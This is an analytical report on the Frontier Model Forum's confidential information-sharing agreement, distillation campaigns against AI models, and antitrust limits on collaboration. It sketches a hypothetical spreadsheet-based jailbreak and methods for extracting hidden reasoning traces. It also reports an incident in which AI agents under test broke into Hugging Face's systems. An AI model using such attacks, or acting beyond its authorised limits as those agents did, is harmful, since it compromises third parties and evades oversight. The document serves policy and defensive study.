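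The members had already considered how much of this kind of knowledge to release. In March 2025, the Forum also published a brief on reporting the results of biological safety tests. According to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), the brief sorts results into those to make public, those to share only with trusted expert networks, and those a company should keep private.

The agreement probably excludes much of what the companies have told each other about propaganda. OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about the Kenyan account that mass-produced political posts involved no weapon, hacking or weakness in a model, so the two companies presumably used another route. The scope is intentionally narrow. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from May of that year, explains that the agreement targets serious risks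 specific to frontier AI, which are hard to handle through channels built for AI in general.

### The nine permitted uses

The May 2026 brief contains the most detailed public account of the agreement, including nine purposes a company may use the shared information for. The right-hand column of the table is an inference from the Forum's wording, because the Forum has published no list of prohibitions.

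| Permitted use | What it covers | What seems to fall outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Detection systems, indicators, profiles of threat actors | Studying a rival's ordinary customers |
| Safe development of models | Safety-specific training, including artificial examples that address a known gap | Training that makes a model more capable in general |
| Incident response | Preparing countermeasures to particular threats in advance | Plans to profit from a rival's breach |
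| Model evaluations | Benchmarks and red-teaming (simulated attacks) that look for safety and security risks | Performance comparisons for marketing |
| Safeguards | Defenses against known attack methods | Using the method to extract a rival's outputs |
| Safety research | Research that promotes responsible development and independent evaluations | Research for new products |
| Safety guidance | Internal policies and compliance procedures on AI safety and security | Pricing, or the timing of a release |
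| Monitoring and detection systems | Spotting odd behavior, unauthorized access or misuse | Monitoring customers for commercial purposes |
| Vulnerability assessments | Finding and fixing gaps in the company's own systems | Probing another company's systems |

Several of the categories overlap, and most of the restriction comes from a phrase that the Forum repeats with small variations, "for safety and security purposes only". That phrase is easy to apply to a sales pitch but harder to apply to training. A company that receives a collection of jailbreaks and the harmful answers they produced may generate similar prompts and train its model to refuse them, but it may not use the answers to teach its model how to write malware. However, a model that learns to recognize malware also learns something about malware, and the company's engineers would have to judge for themselves how much of that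 learning is acceptable.

The list does not include publishing the information, warning customers, telling the police or a regulator, or warning a developer outside the Forum. The full contract may allow some of these. For example, confidentiality agreements usually make an exception for disclosures that the law requires, and the entry on safety research mentions "independent" evaluations, which may leave room for outside testers.

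The limits can restrict how a company uses shared information, but its staff will still know it. An executive who learns that a competitor's unreleased model can break into networks unaided also learns that this is possible and roughly how far behind their own company is. The nine permitted uses do not include changing product plans in response, but nobody could prove afterwards that the company had done so. The Forum partly addresses this by bringing together the technical teams that build defenses, which should keep most of the information away from the people who set prices and release dates.

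### How one finding would travel

In a hypothetical case, Google's testers find that Gemini will write a working attack on a water plant's control software if they hide the request in a spreadsheet, with one harmless-looking step in each cell. The trick counts as a vulnerability because it is a jailbreak, and it falls among the severe risks because it produces an attack on infrastructure. If the spreadsheets only made Gemini write insults, the trick would still be a jailbreak but would probably fall outside the agreement.

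Google then decides whether to share the report. None of the Forum's public documents obliges it to do so or sets a deadline. The possible recipients are Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It is unclear whether Google could choose only some of them, or whether they would learn that the report came from Google.

If Anthropic receives the spreadsheets, for example, the agreement allows it to test the prompts on Claude, adjust a filter to catch them, train Claude to refuse thousands of generated variations, and add the technique to the tests that future models must pass. Its security staff may also search account records for customers who have already tried the technique. Anthropic may not train Claude on Gemini's attack code to improve its hacking ability, and its sales staff may not tell a water company that Gemini is unsafe.

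If the trick also works on a Mistral model that Microsoft resells, Microsoft could presumably block the spreadsheets with its own filter, as it did with Skeleton Key, because the permitted uses include better defenses against known attack methods. Microsoft probably could not explain the reason to Mistral, but Google could, because the published limits apply only to recipients and the finding is Google's own.

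Google may learn more as it investigates. If its logs show a ransomware gang using the spreadsheets, the gang's addresses and account patterns count as threat information. If Google finds that Gemini can plan and carry out the whole attack by itself once the safeguards are off, that is a capability of concern. Because the agreement is voluntary, Google could share the jailbreak but withhold the finding about the capability, and it would have commercial reasons to do so.

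### What the Forum reports about the first year

For most of 2025 the Forum claimed only that the arrangement existed. In December 2025, Meserole's *Annual Letter from the Executive Director* listed the agreement and a mechanism for secure sharing among the year's achievements but did not mention any exchange that had taken place. The annual report it introduced repeated the three categories and gave no figures on sharing.

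The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of 16 February 2026 gave the first account of actual exchanges. The Forum wrote that its members had "successfully shared" the information the agreement covers, and mentioned security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and "enhanced safety protocols".

A jailbreak repository is presumably a collection of prompts that have bypassed some model's safeguards. It is probably much more useful than a single warning, because engineers can test a new model against the collection before release to see which prompts still work, and repeat the test after each change. The safety protocols would also be useful if, as their name suggests, they describe defenses.

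The Forum cited no case of one member reporting a capability of concern to another. Its statement that members had shared "the covered information" could include such a report, but its examples all concern attacks and defenses. This is what one would expect if companies most readily disclose the findings they lose least by sharing.

The Forum has also used information from the exchange to develop resources on dual-use prompts, which are requests that both a legitimate user and an attacker might make. For instance, a vaccine researcher and an attacker might both ask how a virus gets into human cells, and a company has to decide how much of an answer its model should give. The resources include datasets for testing models on biological and cyber questions, and documents on emerging practice for model outputs. If the companies use them, an attacker has less to gain from trying the same question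 on each company's chatbot.

The Forum said in February that it aimed to share more about these resources later in 2026. Its *Publications* list, whose latest entry is from 31 July, has no title containing "dual-use prompts". A July brief on testing models in several languages for CBRN and cyber risks may draw on the same work, however. The Forum may never release some of the material, because it considers some of its tools too sensitive to publish.

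The Forum's description of the results became more confident during the spring. In February it said the information had "supported firms' efforts" to make their models safer. In May it called the first year's results "promising" and credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". The May statement is a causal claim, but the Forum gave no example of an improvement and named no company that had made one. The claim is plausible, since a company with a few hundred working jailbreaks from its competitors could easily improve its filters. However, the Forum is praising its own work, and nobody outside the member companies can check the claim.

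### What outsiders cannot see

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three public documents on the agreement: the 2025 announcement, the February 2026 update and the May 2026 brief. Together they are perhaps a dozen pages long. The contract is not public.

The documents also do not state how many items the members have exchanged, in which categories, or how long after discovery. They do not disclose whether all six companies contribute or whether two or three supply nearly everything. "Voluntary" implies that no member has a general duty to share, but the contract could still contain narrower obligations, such as acknowledging a report or telling the sender when a fix is in place. The documents do not mention any penalty for a member that misuses or leaks what it receives, or that sends nothing.

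Some of this secrecy protects the public. A published jailbreak repository would be very useful to attackers, and a list of known threat actors would prompt the people on it to change their accounts. Totals and the median time between finding a flaw and reporting it would help attackers very little, and they would show whether the exchange is busy or nearly dormant.

The Forum has a possible reason not to publish counts. Meserole told Congress that channels of this kind should "focus on signal rather than volume", so that important warnings don't get lost among too much technical material. A public tally might tempt companies to send trivial items to raise their numbers. That argument has some force, but it doesn't apply to publishing information about timing or the number of members that contributed in a given year.

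### Enforcement

Sceptics ask whether and how the Forum enforces the agreement. Industry bodies range from publicity exercises to powerful regulators, and a signed agreement does not show where in that range the Forum falls.

The Frontier Model Forum's structure gives it little power over its members. According to its *Our mission* page, representatives of the member companies sit on its operating board, and the companies' fees fund it. The annual report lists six board members, one from each company, most of whom work in policy, public affairs or governance. If a member broke the rules, the people judging it would include its own employee and employees of five competitors. The report also gives operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. This has to pay for all the Forum's work on biology, cybersecurity, safety frameworks and information sharing,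 so it is enough to support a good secretariat but hardly enough for a team of inspectors.

A member could exploit the arrangement without breaking any rules. Finding a jailbreak takes skilled staff and time, and a company that shares nothing may still receive everything its competitors find. If every member did this, the exchange would stop. But the same six companies deal with each other year after year, and one that only takes would risk losing the others' goodwill. That risk is a deterrent only if members can see who contributes, and the Forum has not made clear whether they can.

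The Forum replies that penalties would make matters worse. Its May 2026 brief distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a public authority of a particular event, usually because the law requires it. Sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and depends on trust. The Forum says its value "erodes quickly" if participants fear that it will expose them to regulators, competitors or lawsuits. It advises against rules that would automatically require a company to report a problem to the government if it told a competitor about it, because companies would then share less.

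The Forum also expects that restricting the exchange to a few well-defined risks, and to the teams working on them, will keep the warnings useful enough for companies to keep participating. A company will probably read every warning if it receives twenty relevant ones a year, but will give them to a junior employee if it receives two thousand. The Forum also recommends voluntary channels for near misses and early warning signs that fall below the threshold for a formal report.

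This reply explains well why companies might take part, but it is a weaker reason to trust the outcome. It depends on members wanting to share, and they are least willing when a finding is embarrassing or commercially valuable. An incident in July 2026 shows the difficulty. Hugging Face, a platform that hosts downloadable AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from agents built on two of its own models, one of them unreleased, during an internal test. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the incident shows why better requirements for sharing information are needed.

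Under the agreement, an agent that breaks into another company without its developer intending it would seem to count as a capability of concern. OpenAI could have told the other five members immediately, later or not at all. Hugging Face, the victim, was not a member and so was not part of the exchange. Legal duties to report would cover such cases better than a voluntary agreement. The Forum does not oppose such duties in principle, but it wants precise definitions of a reportable incident and deadlines that leave time for analysis.

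### Opening the exchange to others

The Forum has acknowledged from the start that six companies are too few. In the February 2026 update, it said it intended to pilot sharing with parties outside the Forum, "starting with other frontier AI companies". It also planned more secure channels with governments and a way to distribute tools too sensitive for general release. In May it wrote that it was "working to expand this model".

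The Forum defines a frontier model fairly broadly, as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A developer some months behind the leaders can therefore still qualify. Chinese companies could qualify based on their models' performance, but American firms may not be free to send them technical details of a cyberattack. Meserole asked Congress in June for clearer guidance on what companies may share under export control and antitrust law.

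The Forum has not announced that the pilot has begun. In his testimony, Meserole named no outside participant and urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels instead of building new ones. The Forum's list of publications includes nothing on information sharing after the May brief. When the Forum announced a common scale for rating cyber jailbreaks in November 2026, it invited outside comment on the scale but did not mention the pilot.

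Expanding the exchange conflicts with the Forum's own account of why it works. Every added company makes a leak more likely, and a newcomer that has not met the membership criteria may have no safety team able to use a jailbreak repository responsibly. A pilot could begin with the least dangerous material, such as descriptions of defenses, or send outsiders only warnings about their own models. Leaving other developers out also puts the public at risk, because an attacker who finds one company's models well defended can turn to another's.

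Information sharing with governments is less developed. After the June dispute over Claude Fable 5, Hersman (2026) wrote in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that channels for cyber threats were relatively well developed, but that industry and government had no established mechanism for sharing information on biological risks. Governments hold much of the intelligence on who is seeking biological weapons, and most of it is secret. The Forum's members can therefore tell each other which prompts produce dangerous biological information without knowing which of their customers would worry a government.

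Other groups have begun to design wider exchanges. In August 2026 an alliance of more than 120 organizations, led by the chip maker Nvidia, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, justified the plan on the grounds that no widely adopted framework existed for sharing AI failures in confidence. The Forum's agreement was by then 16 months old, but it had never been open to most of these organizations. The SAFE draft provides for prompt notification of every affected organization and for independent governance that no single vendor can control. The Forum's public description of its own agreement includes neither. However, SAFE was still a draft, and it is easier for six companies to be candid with each other than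 for 120.

Three of the Forum's members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, also hope to launch a new standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they modeled the body on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, and that it would set standards for reporting safety incidents, among other things. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, but in September the AI companies had still not settled whether to give their own body the same power.

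## Sharing data on the mass copying of model outputs

The best-documented use of the Frontier Model Forum's channel is against commercial rivals rather than hackers. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to share data on companies that train their own models on the outputs of other companies' models.

### How the copying works

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, using the teacher's answers to a large number of questions. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make small, cheap versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from February 2026, calls distillation authorized when it happens inside one company or under a permissive license. Adversarial distillation usually involves hidden or indirect access and breaks the teacher's terms of use.

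Copiers especially want reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before it answers, because a student model learns more from the working than from the answer. Most companies hide these traces from users, so a copier may ask the model to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer, or to correct a chain of reasoning that the student produced. The copier can also have the model grade the student's work and use the grades as rewards in further training.

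Honest customers do all of these things too, and the Forum considers this the main obstacle to detection. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a typical prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any consultant might send that prompt, but it looks suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts that share payment methods and send requests at synchronized times.

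Mass copying may be almost undetectable from a single account. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so copiers there go through resellers who run thousands of fraudulent accounts and replace each one that gets banned. One such network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a later campaign that Anthropic attributed to operators linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. Almost 25,000 accounts made 28.8 million exchanges (each a prompt and its reply) between 22 April and 5 June 2026, or about 26 per account per day, which is ordinary use for a programmer.

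### Anthropic's accusations of February 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude on an "industrial scale" by generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and write out reasoning step by step. It also had Claude produce harmless versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from those subjects. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types to collect material on coding, tool use and computer vision, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. MiniMax focused on coding and on agents that use tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the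 campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic caught this campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

Anthropic wrote that it had "high confidence" in each attribution. It relied on internet addresses, the servers involved, and metadata, the technical details that accompany a request. Anthropic traced some of the metadata to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched some to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, industry partners had also seen the same actors on their own platforms, so companies were already exchanging some information by then.

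Anthropic also wrote that it was publishing to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome, but the post contains only totals, descriptions and one approximate prompt. It includes no address or account pattern specific enough for another developer to search for. Anthropic said it was sharing those technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities.

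None of the three firms had answered the accusations when TechInformed reported them. China's Commerce Ministry responded much later to similar charges from the US government, saying they had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

Before Anthropic complained, OpenAI had told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees were getting around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest outputs, according to Just Security. Google had also reported a rise in such attempts on its models in the last quarter of 2025 but accused nobody by name, according to Urwin (2026), in *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*.

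### The exchange reported in April

On 6 April, six weeks after Anthropic's post, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect copying that breaks their terms of service. Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The companies' own statements partly support the report. Anthropic had already said it was passing indicators to other labs, and OpenAI said in September that it had given the Forum information about a campaign against its models.

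Neither company has described the data in detail, but it presumably resembles the addresses, payment methods, timing and metadata that Anthropic used for attribution. Such data is useful to a competitor because copiers rarely rely on one supplier. In September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which accuses six Chinese firms of copying Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. According to the agencies, the firms deliberately spread their requests over several providers, and their software switches to another route when one is blocked. A reseller that Anthropic bans can therefore switch to ChatGPT the same day, unless OpenAI knows what to look for.

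The September case was worth sharing for a second reason, because it also involved a weakness in the models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes users who manipulated models into reproducing reasoning that OpenAI normally hides. OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users, an average of only four each. By 28 July, when OpenAI shut the campaign down, it had found 15,000 suspicious users. It then fixed the bug that made the method possible. It said other companies' models had the same weakness, so a warning would have let Forum members repair their own systems as well as search their accounts.

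OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of this activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but it published no evidence. It told Johnson (2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*) that it would share nothing more "for security reasons". It has not disclosed whether the Forum's members heard about the campaign in July, while it was running, or only around the time of the public post on 30 September.

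The exchange leaves out some of the companies involved. The agencies list Grok among the copied models, but its developer does not belong to the Forum. Much of the traffic also passes through cloud platforms and through aggregators, which resell many companies' models and strip out the details that identify a user. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run clouds, belong to the Forum, but the aggregators do not. Five months after the three developers had reportedly begun sharing, the agencies recommended that American companies "establish" intelligence sharing across model providers, clouds and aggregators, so they evidently didn't think the existing arrangement covered enough.

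### Safety and revenue

The developers argue that this copying is a safety matter because a copied model can lack the original's safeguards. A student model trained on Claude's answers can acquire some of Claude's skill, but not the filters and monitoring that Anthropic runs around Claude. A copier who wants only useful answers will also discard the refusals, so the student may not learn to refuse. If the copier releases the model for anyone to download, nobody can take it back. On this view, the copying is one of the "threats" covered by the Forum agreement. It fits the literal wording well, since using fake accounts in a country where a company does not sell is plainly unauthorized access.

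An experiment gives some support to part of this. OpenAI trained student models on programming and defensive security tasks, giving some a teacher model's exact reasoning traces and others only summaries. The students with the exact traces did better, according to O'Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. So copying can transfer skills that matter for hacking, and hiding the traces gives some protection. OpenAI's November post *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which reported the experiment, presents the whole subject as a safety issue.

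But the experiment measured capability, and the safety argument also depends on copied models having weaker safeguards than they would have had without copying. Anthropic wrote only that such models are "unlikely to retain" safeguards. MiniMax would have to build its own safeguards for a new model however it had obtained the training data, and it could do that well or badly. The clearest effect of copying is that a company with unknown safeguards gets a capable model sooner. That is still a real concern, but a narrower one than safeguards being "stripped out".

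There is also plenty of evidence for the commercial reading. Anthropic described the targets as Claude's "most differentiated capabilities", meaning coding, tool use and reasoning by agents, which are also what its customers pay for. The agencies accuse Alibaba of copying to improve customer service dialogue and character creation, which pose no obvious danger to the public. They also write at length about money, including how much DeepSeek saved and how misleading its published training cost of $5.6 million is. In June, when Anthropic complained about Alibaba in a letter to two senators, Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asked whether a company preparing to sell shares could defend its lead against Chinese imitators, which would matter to investors whether or not the copies were safe.

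Anthropic also has a policy interest. It supports limits on selling advanced chips to China, and people often cite Chinese developers' rapid progress as evidence that those limits do not work. Anthropic responded in its February post that this progress depends "in significant part" on copying, which needs advanced chips, so the limits should stay. A memo from Fudan University in Shanghai noted that Anthropic made the accusations and the case for chip controls in the same announcement. Fortune (2026) discussed the complaint alongside Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of a copyright dispute with authors. The settlement does not make Anthropic wrong about fake accounts, but authors may fairly ask why learning from someone else's output is now considered theft.

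A sharper criticism came from China, though the writer had little sympathy for the accused. Huxiu's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), whose title calls the founders of Chinese AI firms politically stupid, argues that the term "distillation attack" covers three different wrongs: breaking a contract by training on a model's outputs, opening accounts by fraud, and secretly sending one's own users' requests to Claude. Anthropic had made the last charge on 10 September, and the practice would trouble those users whichever model received their messages. The article argues that the single term is meant to get Congress to outlaw training on model outputs in itself.

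The public evidence for the wider claims is uneven. In July Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers objected that the accusation came without evidence, and some pointed to technical innovations in Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). The September advisory gave more detail, some of it careless. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 first came out. For Moonshot they list gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away under a permissive license, so distilling it is authorized by the Forum's own definition. The agencies also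 call copying the "core" of the Chinese firms' strategy, but neither they nor Anthropic measured how much it contributed (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*).

Both motives are probably at work, and the companies' behavior so far doesn't distinguish them, because the same accounts threaten both revenue and safety. Every firm that Anthropic, OpenAI and the agencies have named in these disclosures is Chinese. A better test would be whether the Forum's members exchanged data on an American start-up that had copied Claude and kept strict safeguards. The safety case looks strongest for hacking skills and the reasoning behind them. For customer service dialogue, "safety" seems mostly a convenient label, and such cases probably don't belong in an exchange meant for serious risks to the public.

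### Why the companies publicized this

The Forum's members keep their exchange of jailbreaks almost entirely private. But Anthropic named the firms involved in copying model outputs and gave a total for each at the start.

The difference makes sense because reporting a jailbreak means admitting a flaw, whereas a company that reports copying presents itself as the victim and tells its customers that competitors badly want what it sells. The recipients are also on the reporting company's side, since the accused are outside the Forum and compete with all its members. Publishing a total such as "24,000 accounts" doesn't give attackers anything they can use. The companies also want action from Washington that depends on public support, and Osmonbekov notes that current export controls do not cover this kind of copying.

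The public disclosures are not detailed enough to use. OpenAI treated the July campaign much as companies treat a jailbreak, because it involved a flaw that other models shared. It fixed the flaw, informed the Forum, waited about two months, and published an outline without the evidence behind its attribution.

### Whether the copying fell

The companies' figures show more copying after April than before it. The six-week campaign attributed to Alibaba began 16 days after the Bloomberg report, and its 28.8 million exchanges exceeded the combined total of the three campaigns in Anthropic's February post. On 10 September Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of copying Claude's outputs and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The 151 million may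 include the earlier 28.8 million.

These are counts of what Anthropic caught, and better sharing should raise them at first, so the increase doesn't prove that the exchange failed. They also cover different periods, and no one has published an estimate of the copying that went unnoticed. The price of illicit access offers a rough independent check. In early October, Korean columnist 안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, citing The Information, described a Beijing office building where six of about thirty tenants sold Chinese customers access to Claude and other American models for about a tenth of the official price. If bans had made accounts scarce, access should have become expensive. Stolen cards and keys may keep the price low, but at that price losing a few thousand accounts would cost a copier little.

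The clearest measured improvement came from engineering. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI hasn't credited the exchange with any of this improvement, and these figures cover one method of extraction. Anyone with an account can still get ordinary answers, which can also be used to train a student model.

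These defenses also hurt honest customers. O'Shei objects that users pay for the hidden reasoning and need it, because it often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following orders. The NSA, CISA and FBI went further and advised companies to subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers, so that the stolen data is worth less. According to the same advisory, copiers already run quality checks to catch this. A data analyst wrongly flagged as a copier probably doesn't run such checks and would keep relying on the worse answers.

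## Legal limits on what competitors may tell each other

Antitrust law has limited what the Frontier Model Forum's members tell each other even about mass copying, where they have a common interest. Meserole told Congress that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" to discussing how to identify the copying and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which includes his remarks, argues for a new legal exemption.

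The law treats identifying copiers together differently from acting against them together. A company that tells a rival which accounts look suspicious is sharing information. If the two then agree to stop serving a certain reseller, they have jointly decided whom to sell to, and a court might call that a boycott.

### Why information can restrain trade

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a developer that decides alone to hold back a model does not violate it. Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide markets or limit output, are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them almost automatically, whatever the motive. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the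 benefits to it.

Competitors can coordinate by sharing information, even without signing an agreement. Suppose Google told OpenAI that its next model would not be out before spring and would cost twice as much as the last one. OpenAI could then safely postpone its own launch and raise its prices. Felstead lists future prices, product strategies and data about particular customers as the kinds of information most likely to cause legal trouble, and adds planned release dates for AI developers.

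The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can all enforce these rules. Private plaintiffs can also sue and seek three times their losses. Informal reassurance from federal officials therefore does not remove the legal risk.

### From an indicator to an agreed delay

Sharing an indicator of misuse, such as an email address that North Korean hackers used for phishing, carries the least legal risk because it reveals nothing about any company's prices or product plans. The risk grows if a company shares whole account records rather than only the relevant details. One reseller that Anthropic caught had mixed requests meant to copy its model with other customers' requests, so a full log of the reseller's traffic would include legitimate customers' activity.

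A jailbreak reveals more, because it shows where a rival's product is weak, but it has no direct bearing on price or output. Felstead thinks testing each other's models and sharing incident reports are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. A jailbreak report becomes a legal concern mainly when it includes commercial details, such as the launch date of the version that will contain the fix.

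A capability result on an unreleased model is the hardest case, because even a useful warning gives competitors information about the next product. The sender can leave out the model's name, price, customers and release date, and describe only the ability, the test and the safeguards. A court would probably apply the rule of reason to what remains, and it would matter whether safety engineers or launch planners received it. The Forum's limits on the use of shared material help here.

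An agreement to delay releases differs from sharing information because the companies are making promises to each other. According to Just Security, the government currently asks for 30 days with a new model before release, and had reportedly considered 90. Several companies might be willing to give 90 days if their rivals did the same. Their motive would be good, but customers would wait two months longer for each model, and a court could treat the agreement as an illegal limit on output.

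### Felstead's analysis and its weak points

Felstead applies the law to "coordinated pausing", a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, developers check their models for dangerous abilities. A company whose model fails stops developing it and notifies the others, which then pause their similar models until safeguards are in place. The notice shares information, while the other companies' pause affects the pace of development.

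The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. If each company stops by its own choice, under public pressure alone, there is no agreement and little risk. A contract to pause, however, may be illegal *per se*. Each company could instead contract with the same outside auditor, but one company's failed test would still hold back its rivals' products. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor and objective tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, as courts have done for sports leagues, whose teams can't sell matches without agreeing on rules. Companies do not violate antitrust law by obeying a law that requires the pause.

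He is much less worried about sharing information. He doubts that legitimate safety work breaks existing law, and expects most of it to survive a challenge. He thinks uncertainty deters companies, because their lawyers see the risk of an expensive investigation and no guarantee that the work is legal.

Felstead suggests several remedies. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees the rule of reason for joint research carried out under a contract, and limits damages to actual losses for companies that notify the government. It covers joint testing and the exchange of research information but excludes agreements that restrict distribution, so he would amend it to allow narrow safety pauses. He would also have the antitrust agencies restore their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with a safe harbor for AI safety. The agencies withdrew the old guidelines in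 December 2024 and were still working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). A developer can also ask the Justice Department for a "business review", a statement of whether the department intends to sue over a plan.

The most serious objection concerns pauses. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) points to the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The society had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap engineering endangers the public, and the Court refused to weigh that danger against the loss of competition. If the same reasoning applies to AI, having a pause judged under the rule of reason would help its defenders less than it seems to, because lives saved would not count as a benefit to competition. Just Security also notes that public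 safety arguments do badly under this test. Another of the Chamber's experts warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Some of the remedies may also be too slow, because a researcher who finds a dangerous jailbreak cannot wait for a formal contract or a months-long review. Agency guidance would be quicker to use once it existed, but Felstead concedes that it would not bind private plaintiffs.

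It is also unclear how much the law deters developers from sharing. Felstead concludes that they avoid deep engagement with each other for fear of legal and reputational consequences, but he doesn't describe an exchange that a company's lawyers stopped. Meserole's testimony and the off-the-record remarks by developers' employees reported in Just Security are better evidence. Even so, the Forum wants clearer rules, and the Just Security writers drafted an earlier version of the exemption they recommend. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and antitrust law gives them a respectable excuse. Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The tips, advance notices and joint tests described earlier all took place without an exemption.

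The law probably affects how rival developers share information more than whether they may share it. According to Just Security, company lawyers do not feel they can let researchers contact their counterparts at other firms directly. This favors a supervised channel such as the Forum's, which is safer for its six members but slower, and is no use to start-ups outside the Forum.

### The cybersecurity precedent

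Security companies had the same problem a decade earlier. The Justice Department and the FTC found that some firms hesitated to share information on cyber threats because their advisers had warned them about antitrust law, and in April 2014 the agencies issued a joint statement that antitrust is not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The statement described how the two agencies would act, but private parties could still sue.

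Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the Act, private companies can exchange a "cyber threat indicator or defensive measure", or help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat, without violating antitrust law. The exchange or help must be for cybersecurity purposes, and the threat must be to an information system or the data in it. According to Just Security, the Act may not have changed much about what was legal, but it made companies far more certain of what the law allowed.

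The Act fits some of the information AI developers exchange. Congress had in mind things like the address of a server that hackers use to attack companies, and a pattern of account activity that exposes a gang stealing access keys probably qualifies too. Most jailbreaks fit badly. For example, a prompt that makes a model explain how to grow a pathogen is dangerous, but it does not damage the developer's computers or data. A jailbreak that tricks an AI agent into handing over its operator's files fits better. Just Security concludes that the Act does not cover the current set of AI risks.

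The Act is also temporary. In June 2026, Roll Call reported that political objections were helping to delay a long-term renewal, and that a bipartisan discussion draft backed by Representative Lori Trahan would extend the Act through fiscal 2035. A company relying on the Act in December 2026 would first have to check that it was still in force.

### The exemption proposed in July 2026

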